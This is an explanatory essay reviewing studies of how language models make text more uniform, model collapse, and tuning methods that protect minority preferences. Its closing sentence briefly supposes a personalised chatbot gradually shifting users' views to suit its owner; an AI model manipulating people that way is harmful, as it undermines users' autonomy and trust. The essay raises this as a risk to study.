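Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations. They chose 100 of these and had more than 70 models each answer every question 50 times, at a temperature of 1. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity score above 0.8, where the maximum is 1.

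Switching models added little variety. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, reached 0.81. Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." A user who asks a second model for a new idea may therefore get much the same one.

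The scores come from an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with related content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. It measures how related two texts are, not whether they agree. "The town should raise the flood wall" and "The town should not raise the flood wall" would probably score high, since they differ by one word. The Cumbrian farmer's post and an engineer's report in favour of flooding the meadows would probably score lower, although they support the same plan.

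Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used a language model to sort answers by their main idea, then compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70, and 20 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. When they sorted the answers by clustering the embeddings instead, the figures were 0.72 and 32 per cent. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61 per cent of all same-question pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but much of the high similarity comes from answering the same question in a similar format. Jiang and colleagues had also compared answers to different questions, which scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Their paper now describes this comparison as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

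The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the answers of 25 models formed two visible groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models and found a river in 90 per cent and weaving in 3 per cent. Of the 750 answers they collected from 15 other models, 80.5 per cent mentioned a river. A sculptor, a pickpocket and a weaver each appeared in 13 to 19 per cent, and every other metaphor in 6 per cent or fewer. Of the 37 things to which the models compared time, 26 appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors. Similarly, a model might include a minority view when it lists several options but almost never give it as its only answer.

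Neither study establishes that people would have given more varied answers. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, and if asked for one metaphor, they might choose it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Most of the questions are also requests for creative writing, so they offer only indirect evidence about contested opinions. Survey comparisons on those opinions at least include human answers.

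### Reward models and contested answers

Jiang and colleagues also gathered 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers, and compared them with the scores of six reward models, 56 language models and four models used as judges. The models' scores followed people's average ratings less closely among answers that people rated about equally or disagreed on.

Part of this drop occurs because contested answers tend to have middling average ratings, since an average near 1 or 5 leaves little room for disagreement. This narrower range lowers the correlation even if the reward model is just as accurate. Suppose a reward model's score is the average human rating plus a random error, and average ratings and errors both have a variance of 1. The correlation between scores and average ratings is then 0.71. If we keep only a set of answers whose average ratings have a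 variance of 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.45.

The finding still matters for preference tuning, because if a reward model scores two equally popular answers differently, it creates a preference that raters don't have, and tuning then magnifies it.

### Rewriting human texts

A model's repetitiveness affects human writing only if people use its words. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts to see whether this is happening. Its experiments isolate how models change a text, but its observational part follows writing on the web over a period when many other things were changing too.

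In the main experiment, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT's release. The models received neutral instructions, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. The researchers scored every text for writing complexity and compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting. A lower variance after rewriting means that plain and elaborate writers have become harder to tell apart.

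Sourati and colleagues report significant falls in variance of 21 to 50 per cent. In standard deviation, which dispersion retention uses, the falls are about 11 to 29 per cent. The main results table is slightly less uniform, with significant falls in ten of its 12 combinations of model, instruction and source, the smallest about 18 per cent. Another combination shows a fall that could be due to chance. In the last, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, variance rose by 23 per cent, which could also be due to chance.

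Of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites, 87 per cent were above 0.95, which suggests that the rewriting kept the meaning. But these scores also come from embeddings and have the same weakness. Changing "the creek be rising" to "the creek is rising" alters the meaning, but the two would probably still score as nearly identical.

In a second experiment, Sourati and colleagues tested whether the rewritten texts still revealed their writers' traits. They trained classifiers to predict those traits from the original texts, then applied the classifiers to the rewrites. The last column shows how much of the classifiers' advantage over a random baseline disappeared.

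| Author's trait | F1 on originals | F1 on rewrites | Random baseline | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 35.1 | 26.0 | 24.4 | 85% |
| Moral values | 64.0 | 57.8 | 52.1 | 52% |
| Empathy | 65.7 | 60.3 | 54.1 | 47% |
| Political affiliation | 66.4 | 59.1 | 49.0 | 42% |
| Personality | 65.8 | 60.2 | 51.4 | 39% |
| Gender | 69.4 | 62.3 | 49.5 | 36% |

After rewriting, the classifiers tended to err toward labeling authors as older, male or Democratic, and they more often labeled Republicans as Democrats. These labels reflect a text's wording, and a rewrite could preserve a Republican's argument in words that the classifier associates with Democrats. The classifiers were also trained only on unedited writing. One trained on rewritten texts might find other traces of the author, so the table may overstate how much information was lost.

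The study's claims about particular words are weaker. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the links between pronouns and extraversion, and between friend-related words and loyalty, among those that rewriting weakened. The first correlation fell from 0.064 to 0.055 and the second from 0.075 to 0.060, small changes that took both below the threshold for statistical significance. The tendency of women to use more negative-emotion words than men weakened more clearly, shrinking by nearly two-thirds.

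### Writing on the web since ChatGPT

In the observational part of their study, Sourati and colleagues followed 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles from the American site Patch, and 80,238 computer science abstracts. The data run from 2018 to late 2023 for Patch and to late 2024 for the others. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the monthly variance of writing complexity began to trend downwards, or did so more steeply, in all three. The abstracts had already been growing more alike before the release. Only Patch showed an immediate drop in variance.

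The researchers also tested whether the share of texts that a detector classed as machine-written helped to predict later changes in variance. It did for Reddit and the abstracts but not for Patch. The Reddit result may reflect chance, because the test used 20 months of past values of both series and had only 83 months of data. The study also had no comparison group of similar writers without access to chatbots, so a change in who posts stories, or in what a research field expects of an abstract, could have produced the same trend. The experiments make it plausible that language models contributed, but they don't show how much.

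### Indian and American writers with the same suggestions

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied short suggestions that appear as someone types, a more ordinary kind of help than rewriting a finished text. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States and randomly assigned them to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. Each wrote at least 50 words in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking a boss for leave.

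The average embedding similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a small-to-medium effect (*d* = 0.44). Texts also grew more alike within each country, though by less (0.26 for Indians and 0.33 for Americans). To find out which group's writing had shifted, Agarwal and colleagues compared each country's assisted texts with the other country's unassisted ones. Indians' texts moved towards Americans' by 0.22, and Americans' moved towards Indians' by 0.12.

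These effect sizes are more informative than the tiny p-values, because the tests treated nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent observations even though the texts came from 118 people and each appeared in dozens of pairs.

A classifier trained separately on each condition identified the writer's country 90.6 per cent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 per cent with them. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55 per cent of the time, so the suggestions removed most of the detectable difference between Indian and American emails. The emails did not mention festivals or dishes that could identify the writer's country, which suggests that style changed as well as subject. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain the drop in accuracy, because grammatical errors fell by a similar amount in both countries.

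The suggestions appeared to have little effect on the subjects participants chose. The first festival GPT-4o suggested was always Christmas, but 3 of 24 Indians wrote about Christmas without suggestions and 5 of 36 did with them, nearly the same share. Indian public figures were the subject of 54 per cent of the unassisted essays and 44 per cent of the assisted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

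The loss was mostly in the detail. Writing about Diwali without suggestions, one Indian participant described worshipping cows and the goddess Laxmi with the family. An essay written with suggestions called the festival a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which would suit almost any holiday. An unassisted essay on biryani described the Malabar style, with nutmeg and a date chutney, while an assisted one praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". An audit that counted mentions of Diwali would find no difference between the two festival essays.

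Indian participants used a more varied vocabulary with suggestions than without, which brought them level with the Americans. A measure of variety within texts would therefore have shown an improvement, even though the difference between the groups had disappeared.

### How a rare view disappears when models learn from models

Texts like these end up on the web, and developers collect the web to train new models. Developers also train on model output deliberately, for example in the instruction data for *Olmo 3*. In the simplest version of this loop, a rare view can disappear even if the models have no bias against it.

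Suppose 1 per cent of a town's texts argue for flooding the meadows, and a new model learns from a random sample of 100. The chance that none of the 100 contains the argument is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the sample leaves out the farmer's argument, a model that reproduces the sample exactly will never make that argument, and neither will any later model that learns only from its output. If the argument survives the first round, it can still be lost in the next. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53 per cent after two rounds and 73 per cent after five. Its average share across runs stays the same, because in a few runs it becomes more common by luck, but once its share reaches zero it cannot recover. If the process continues indefinitely, only one view will remain, and the chance that it will be the farmer's is 1 per cent.

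If a view appears in a share q of texts, the chance that a sample of M texts misses it entirely is (1 − q)^M, or roughly e^(−qM). The chance therefore depends on qM, the expected number of copies in the sample. A sample of 10,000 texts would almost never miss a view found in 1 per cent of texts, but it would miss a view found in one text in 10,000 about 37 per cent of the time. Pretraining collections are so large that chance alone is likely to exclude only very rare material, such as the detail about the farmer's field where water collects early.

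Preference tuning increases the danger because it can turn an uncommon view into a very rare one. In the earlier calculation with β = 0.1, the tuned model recommended flooding the meadows about once in 25 million answers. If that model generated a million answers, there would be a 96 per cent chance that none of them included the recommendation. A real model trained on answers without it might still arrive at the plan by generalising from other texts, but it would have no examples of how the plan's supporters argue for it.

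### Model collapse, and the case for keeping human data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made this argument famous in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They proved that in simple statistical models, repeated training on the previous model's output eventually removes all variety, and that rare events tend to disappear first. They called this model collapse. They then trained OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and trained each successor on its predecessor's output. Later models predicted real text less well and produced more of the kind of text to which the first model assigned high probability. The deterioration was only minor when the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in every round. They generated text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations, so rare wordings were less likely to appear than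 under random sampling.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), a reply that appeared before the journal version, found that models avoid collapse if synthetic data accumulate alongside the human data instead of replacing them. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse. They consider the most dramatic predictions unrealistic, since many depend on developers deleting all earlier data after each round. But they take the loss of rare data seriously and note that it may harm marginalised groups most.

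The definitions matter because the 2024 reply concerned average error, and a rare view hardly affects an average. Suppose a collection starts with 100 human texts, one of which argues for the meadows, and every round adds 100 machine-written texts that never do. The argument stays in the collection, but after nine rounds its share has fallen from one text in 100 to one in 1,000. Keeping the human data stops the view from disappearing but doesn't preserve its share. New human text would help more, because it can also bring back a view that has gone.

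Researchers still disagree about how much human data is enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and suggests that every round of training may need fresh real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that the source of the synthetic data determines whether a model collapses. In its mathematical setting, a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if that other model draws only on stable sources. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found in their pilot that fresh human text is also becoming harder to identify.

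### Which groups lose first

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether the loop harms some groups before general performance suffers. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then trained it for five more rounds on biographies it had generated. In one version it continued the openings of real biographies, and in the other it wrote new ones after seeing three real examples. The gender gap in the table is an index based on how much more reliably the model recognises one sex's occupations than the other's. MMLU is a general knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25.

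| Round | Gender gap, real openings | MMLU, real openings | Gender gap, three examples | MMLU, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

In the first round the gap widened while general knowledge barely changed, which supports the hypothesis. By the fifth round, the gap had widened further with real openings, but with three examples it had returned almost to its starting point as the model's general knowledge fell to the level of guessing. Proskurina and colleagues emphasise that perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved throughout. But they measured it on each round's own training data, and machine-written text is easy to predict. A developer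 who relied on perplexity would have missed both the wider gap and the lost knowledge.

Developers often keep only the synthetic texts that resemble a trusted reference collection. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved that this selection accelerates collapse when the reference is incomplete. The selection then removes rare cases that the reference lacks, much as a quality filter trained on polished prose could remove the farmer's post.

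For dialects and small languages, the case so far rests more on argument than on measurement. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) points out that the features most likely to vanish, such as rare regional words and constructions, are often what make a dialect distinctive. A model could keep the dialect's most common features and lose the rest, leaving something like the exaggerated African American Language (AAL) that native speakers noticed in models' output. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) adds that communities with little text are under the most pressure to supplement it with synthetic text, and so risk contaminating what they have. Both arguments are plausible, but testing them would mean training several generations of a model on a dialect, counting which features survive, and having native speakers judge the result.

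### From texts to thinking

The experiments show that particular models, used in particular ways, make texts more alike. Sourati and colleagues suggest at the end of their writing study that more uniform language could also narrow the range of people's thought, but they did not measure thought. The trends they found on the web may have a simpler explanation. If models wrote some of the newer posts, the variance could fall even if human authors wrote exactly as before. A first check would be to compare only the texts that the detector classed as human.

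The Indian and American experiment has the same gap. Participants' essays changed while they were shown suggestions, but nobody asked them to write again without help. A participant who accepted a phrase about happiness and warmth presumably still knew how their family celebrates Diwali. Agarwal and colleagues cite more direct evidence that models can change opinions. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, writing with an opinionated model moved people's views towards the model's. This does not establish that opinions across a population become more alike, which depends on people's initial views and whether they all use models with similar leanings.

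Uniform texts could harm minority viewpoints even if they changed nobody's thinking at first. In their earlier review, Sourati and colleagues warn that homogenised text may make marginal forms of language less visible and reinforce dominant ways of reasoning. If the farmer's neighbours all post model-polished arguments for the wall, a newcomer to the town may never come across the case for the meadows. Researchers could measure an effect on thinking by randomly assigning people to write with or without a model for several months, then having both groups argue about an unfamiliar local problem without one. Human readers could count the distinct positions and reasons in each group, which would avoid the blind spot of the embedding scores.

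## Trials of training objectives that protect minority preferences

New human writing can bring a rare view back into the training data, but preference tuning can then remove it from the model's outputs. Several research teams have therefore changed the tuning objective. Some keep a single reward model and soften its effect. Others train a reward model for each group and tune for whichever group is worst off, or give each group or person a separate model. Few of these trials involved real people from a minority. Most used either raters who weren't sorted into groups or groups generated by a program.

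### Soft Preference Learning

In Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues replace the single penalty weight β with two: α (alpha) for the variety of answers and β for the pull towards the reference model. The objective becomes

E[r(y)] + α × (entropy of π) + β × (average of ln π_ref(y))

For two answers, the best tuned model satisfies

q / (1 − q) = [q₀ / (1 − q₀)]^(β/α) × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/α)

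where q is the tuned model's probability of answer A, q₀ is the reference model's, and p is the share of raters who choose A. If α equals β, this is the standard formula. If α is 1, the raters' odds keep their original size. With an even reference model the first factor is also 1, so an 80/20 split among raters, which is odds of 4 to 1, stays at 80/20.

An uneven reference model still has some effect on the tuned model. In the earlier example, the reference model favoured the flood wall by 99 to 1, while raters preferred the meadows by 60 to 40. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the reference model's odds shrink from 99 to about 1.6, and the tuned model recommends the wall 51 per cent of the time. Standard tuning with the same β gives 63 per cent, and matching the raters' split would give 40 per cent.

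Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, on the HH-RLHF dataset with β at 0.1 and several values of α. The formula gives these results for an 80/20 split and an even reference model:

| α | α divided by β | Majority's answer at the optimum | Among the trained versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard tuning) | 1 | 99.9999% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 2 | 99.9% | Yes |
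| 0.4 | 4 | 97% | Yes |
| 1 | 10 | 80% | No |
| 1.1 | 11 | 78% | Yes |

The ratio of α to β works like a temperature for whole answers. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities of each token separately, so errors accumulate over a long answer. If this flattening raised the chance of a nonsense token from 0.01 to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one in a 200-token answer would rise from 2 to 87 per cent. Soft Preference Learning flattens the probabilities of complete answers instead, so a sensible answer stays more likely than a garbled one.

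Slocum and colleagues generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, in content and in whether they contradicted one another. They compared each kind of difference with three measures of quality. In all nine comparisons, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than raising the ordinary temperature, and in six it also beat more careful ways of sampling. Quality still fell as α rose, though the answers never became mostly nonsense. The best results came between standard tuning and α = 1, where the formula still favours the majority heavily.

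The models also responded 32 times to each statement in the Political Compass test, a questionnaire about economic and social views. At α = 0.2, their stances varied more than after standard tuning. They varied about as much as when the ordinary temperature was set to 1.4, but the text was more coherent, although one answer about class and nationality still included the unclear phrase "In this see-saw, each civilization appears to be divided". The stances were not compared with those of real people, so the test does not show whether their variety matches that of a population. The HH-RLHF ratings came from real people, but the study did not identify any minority among them.

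Mathematics problems show the drawback more clearly. In a separate trial with another preference dataset, even a slight softening (α = 0.11) reduced the share of easy school problems that the model solved on the first try from 34 to 24 per cent. On the hardest problems, variety helped when the model had many attempts, but a user who asks only once doesn't get this benefit. With 128 attempts, the model solved 58 per cent of these problems, compared with 49 per cent after standard tuning.

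Giving the majority some extra weight helps when labels are noisy. If one rater in five clicks the wrong answer to 7 × 8, the tuned model gives that answer 20 per cent of the time with α at 1 and 3 per cent of the time with α at 0.4. But the lower setting would also cut a genuine 20 per cent minority view on the flood plan to 3 per cent of answers. A developer would therefore have to set α by the type of question, or first separate mistakes from settled opinions.

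### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues started from the desired result. They asked which penalty would make a tuned model's probabilities match the reward model's preferences exactly, wrote the condition as a differential equation and solved it. Apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, the only solution is −ln π(y), whose average is the entropy. The objective is therefore

E[r(y)] + entropy of π

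This is the same as Soft Preference Learning with α at 1 and β at 0. The reference model has no influence, so even a model that initially favoured the wall 99 to 1 would end at the raters' 40 per cent.

In practice, removing the reference model ruined the text. When Xiao and colleagues tuned the small model OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity on its own answers was about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard tuning. In effect, it was choosing among thousands of tokens at each step. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token texts, almost all of them gibberish. A reward model trained on readable answers scores gibberish unreliably, and an entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over it.

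Their practical version applies the new penalty only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold, and keeps the standard penalty elsewhere. This makes the text readable again, but it means the reference model's probabilities determine which wordings are protected. The thresholds they tried, from 0.1 to 0.5, are far too high for the probability of a whole answer, so the program presumably checks each token. A rare dialect word, or the first word of an unusual argument, could easily fall below the threshold and get the standard penalty.

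They measured success by how far the tuned model's preference between two of its answers differed from the reward model's. With β at 1, the difference fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, improvements of about 29 and 41 per cent. With β at 0.1, a more usual value, the best improvement for Llama-2-7B was 13 per cent.

Two other results make this less convincing as protection for minorities. The Llama version that improved by 29 per cent had lower entropy, the paper's measure of variety, than the version with standard tuning (0.79 against 1.05). Its answers were also more than twice as long, averaging 254 tokens when the longest average in the study was 256. If nearly all answers run to the length limit, pairs of answers have similar lengths, which alone makes their probabilities less lopsided, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with preferences.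 The raters were again those of HH-RLHF, and the comparison was with a reward model trained on their pooled choices, not with any minority's own ratings.

### Tuning for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the size of groups out of the objective. Developers sort the raters into groups, using known membership or a clustering program, and train one reward model per group. They then tune a single language model to maximise

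the smallest, over all groups g, of { E[r_g(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

During tuning, the program repeatedly checks which group's average reward is lowest and adjusts the model to raise it.

Suppose the town has two groups, and each plan has these values for them on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Plan | Value to the 90% who want the wall | Value to the 10% who want the meadows |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 1 | 0 |
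| Dredging | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Meadows | 0 | 1 |

Maximising the average always selects the wall, which gives an average value of 0.9 but nothing to the minority. Under the max-min solution without the penalty, the model recommends dredging 91 per cent of the time and the meadows 9 per cent, which gives both groups about 0.55. The farmer is better off, but mostly because the model recommends a compromise. The objective protects her group's satisfaction but does not guarantee how often anyone will hear her argument.

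MaxMin-RLHF also needs enough ratings from the minority to learn the minority's preferences. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated one of the original experiments on film reviews, in which an artificial majority preferred positive reviews and an artificial minority preferred short ones. The minority had to supply about 20 per cent of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

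Their alternative assumes that groups care about many of the same traits but give them different weights. It learns the traits from everyone's ratings and each group's weights from that group's ratings. The reward model in the film test is built on GPT-2, an early language model that represents a text as 768 numbers, so a separate linear reward model for each group needs 768 weights. With two shared traits, each group needs only two. According to the paper's error bounds, if a group supplies 1 per cent of the ratings, learning its reward model separately makes the possible error about ten times as large, other things being equal.

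Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on two tasks with artificial groups. In the first, the majority wanted short film reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were positive and, to a lesser extent, short. In the second, the majority wanted brief solutions to school mathematics problems and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. A program assigned every preference. The scores measure how well the tuned model's answers suited the minority.

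| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True preferences known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

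As the minority in the film test shrank from 20 to 1 per cent of the data, its score fell by 12.3 per cent under MaxMin-RLHF and by 5.5 per cent under SharedRep-RLHF. The second figure is a percentage of the final score; as a percentage of the starting score, which the MaxMin-RLHF figure uses, the fall was 5.2 per cent. Either way, SharedRep-RLHF helped the minority considerably when its data was scarce.

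The mathematics results are less consistent. Separate reward models did better once the minority supplied 15 per cent of the data, probably because there was then enough data to learn from and the shared traits had become a constraint. SharedRep's score also fell as the minority's share rose, which is hard to explain except by chance differences between training runs. The published margins, at most 0.004 in this task, are much too small to account for such differences.

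The film test also suits the shared approach because it was designed so that both groups cared about length. Ratings from the rest of the town can help a reward model recognise a clear or well-argued answer, but they provide little information about things only the farmer's group values, such as what happens to the nesting birds.

### When a tiny or mistaken group steers the model

The max-min rule protects a minority however small it is, which is both its strength and its main danger. In the example of the town, the solution would be the same if only one person in 1,000 wanted the meadows. The average value would then fall from 0.999 to about 0.55 to satisfy that person. This may be right if the minority would otherwise lose its homes, but it is hard to defend if the minority only has a preference about punctuation. Limits on how much any group may lose, like those Wojtowicz and colleagues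 propose, would be less extreme.

It can also be unclear which group is worst off. Pairwise choices reveal only the differences between a group's scores. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model leaves its predictions unchanged but can turn the worst-off group into the best-off one. Artificial groups avoid this problem because their designer gives them a common scale, which real raters lack. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate how much data is enough to identify the worst-off group. By their estimate, halving the gap between it and the next group multiplies that amount by about 16.

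Grouping raters wrongly creates a further risk. If a clustering program puts careless raters together, their reward model will give almost every answer the same score, because their choices are close to random. If that score happens to be low, changing the answers can't raise it much. The careless group then remains the worst off, and the model everyone uses is trained on noise in that group's scores. Mukherjee and colleagues assigned the groups themselves, so their trials couldn't show how often this would happen.

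Two later studies used programs to find the groups. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, describe Preference-Aware RLHF, which clusters raters by the answers they prefer and trains a separate reward model for each cluster. It has no max-min step. They simulated 60 raters in three groups that wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. The clusters only partly matched the true groups, scoring 0.44 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

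| Group | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First labelled "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second labelled "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The percentages show how often a reward model picked the answer that a simulated rater preferred. The improvement for the two "minorities" is large, but each group had 20 raters, so none was a minority in size. The single reward model was also right less often than chance, so it poorly represents a working RLHF system. It probably learned little because one group's preference for short answers cancelled another's preference for long ones.

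The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points, and the "majority" was now served worst. Testing used a quarter of the 971 comparisons, about 80 per group, so each group's figure could be off by about 10 points and the gap could have narrowed by chance. Gopinadh and colleagues did not tune a language model, so their trial shows that pooling can hide conflicting preferences, but not that users would get better answers.

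Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, used ratings by real people who had sought emotional support in online chats. They defined the minority as people who gave four or five stars no more than 60 per cent of the time. Those people may have had unusual needs or simply received poor support. The program starts with two copies of a model, assigns each person to the copy that predicts their conversations better, retrains both copies and repeats the process. It then uses the two as separate reference models, so that a reference model shaped by the majority doesn't constrain predictions for everyone else.

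The tuned model predicts users' ratings rather than writing replies. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the separate reference models raised the average F1 for low and high ratings from 55 to 57 in one version and from 55 to 61 in another, but lowered it from 61 to 59 in a third. Fu and colleagues suspect that the GPT-4.1-mini explanations used to train the third version added noise.

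### Reward models for countries

A single model has to compromise between groups, but each group could instead have its own reward model. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (June 2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues trained separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. This trial comes closest to using real minority raters, because people in those countries had talked to chatbots and rated the answers for PRISM, a public dataset. The researchers left out Britain and the United States because they regarded those countries' views as the majority's.

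The method starts with a general reward model and has two steps. The first is a filter that discards pairs of answers on which the general model already agrees with the country's rater. The second gives each remaining pair a weight. In its simplest form, if A is the answer the rater preferred and r is the general model's score, the weight is

the smaller of 1 and e^(r(A) − r(B))

The pair gets a weight of 0.82 if the general model scores B higher by 0.2, but only 0.14 if it scores B higher by 2, so a strong disagreement counts much less than a mild one. Oh and colleagues reason that a strong disagreement is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme view. That is plausible for careless ratings, but the same rule gives little weight to a country's most distinctive preferences, and the weights depend only on the general model's scores, not on what the answers contain.

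They tested the method with two general reward models, an older one from OpenAssistant and the larger Tülu 3. The last column covers only the test pairs on which the OpenAssistant model disagreed with a country's raters. All figures are accuracies averaged across the seven countries.

| Training on the country's ratings | OpenAssistant, all pairs | Tülu 3, all pairs | OpenAssistant, disagreeing pairs |
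|---|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.6% | 62.6% | 0%, by definition |
| All pairs, equal weight | 62.1% | 62.9% | 27.4% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 39.1% | 63.0% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 63.0% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 61.4% | 40.6% |
| Filter and weights, tuned settings | 63.4% | 61.8% | 28.7% |

A reward model trained only on pairs where a country's raters disagreed with the general model learned to contradict the general model. The OpenAssistant averages imply that it was right on only about a third of the pairs where the raters and the general model agreed. People in Chile and Canada want many of the same things from a chatbot, so a reward model for Chile has to reflect those shared preferences too.

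Adding the weights fixed this, but the best version was only 1.3 points more accurate than ordinary training on all the country's ratings, and with Tülu 3 the filter made results worse. On the disagreeing pairs, the best version was right 28.7 per cent of the time, barely more than ordinary training, so it still missed most of what distinguished a country's raters from the general model. The filter did choose useful data. In a separate comparison with the same weights, accuracy was 63.7 per cent with the filtered pairs and 60.3 per cent with the same number of pairs chosen at random.

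The samples were also small. Some countries may have had just over 20 respondents, and only 15 per cent of respondents were in the test set, so a country's result could depend on three or four people. All the conversations were in English, which is a serious limitation for Chile and Mexico. Oh and colleagues tested how well the reward models predict ratings, but did not show that a tuned chatbot serves those countries better.

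They also warn that a national label can hide minorities within a country and encourage stereotypes. Standard tuning would also make the most common opinions in each country more dominant, so a separate model for Chile could keep Chilean views from being outvoted by the rest of the world but still exaggerate the Chilean majority's view. A reward model for the farmer's town would favour the wall for the same reason.

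### Reward models for individuals

Personalised tuning avoids group labels by learning from each user. A personalised reward model can add a part for one user to a part that everyone shares:

r(user, answer) = r_shared(answer) + r_user(answer)

The shared part covers qualities like accuracy and clear writing, so a user's ratings only have to show where that user's preferences differ. The developer can then train a small set of extra parameters for each user and leave the main model unchanged. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper from June 2026, cites a system that serves thousands of these add-ons from one graphics processor. A cheaper option is to put the user's preferences and past conversations in the prompt.

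The paper argues that this would serve people with unusual preferences much better without making answers worse for anyone else. It cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a set of tests that includes predicting someone's product ratings and writing headlines in their style. The argument is persuasive for matters of style, because a user who likes long explanations loses nothing when another gets short ones. But LaMP doesn't test whether minority opinions survive, and the paper reports no trial of its own.

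Personalisation raises serious privacy concerns, because a model needs information about someone to adapt to them. The paper acknowledges that even harmless preferences, such as those about tone or topics, can reveal a person's politics, health or sexual orientation. The people who would benefit most from a personalised model may also be the most at risk from its records. For example, someone could use a chatbot's profile of a member of a persecuted religious group to find that person.

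The paper also discusses the danger that users will hear only their own view. If a personalised model recommended to each person in the town the plan they already favoured, its answers would match the town's opinions exactly and score perfectly on distributional pluralism, but the farmer's argument would reach only the tenth of the town who already accepted it. The model might also make people so comfortable with their present opinions that they keep them, or it could use the arguments that work on each person to gradually shift their views to suit its owner.

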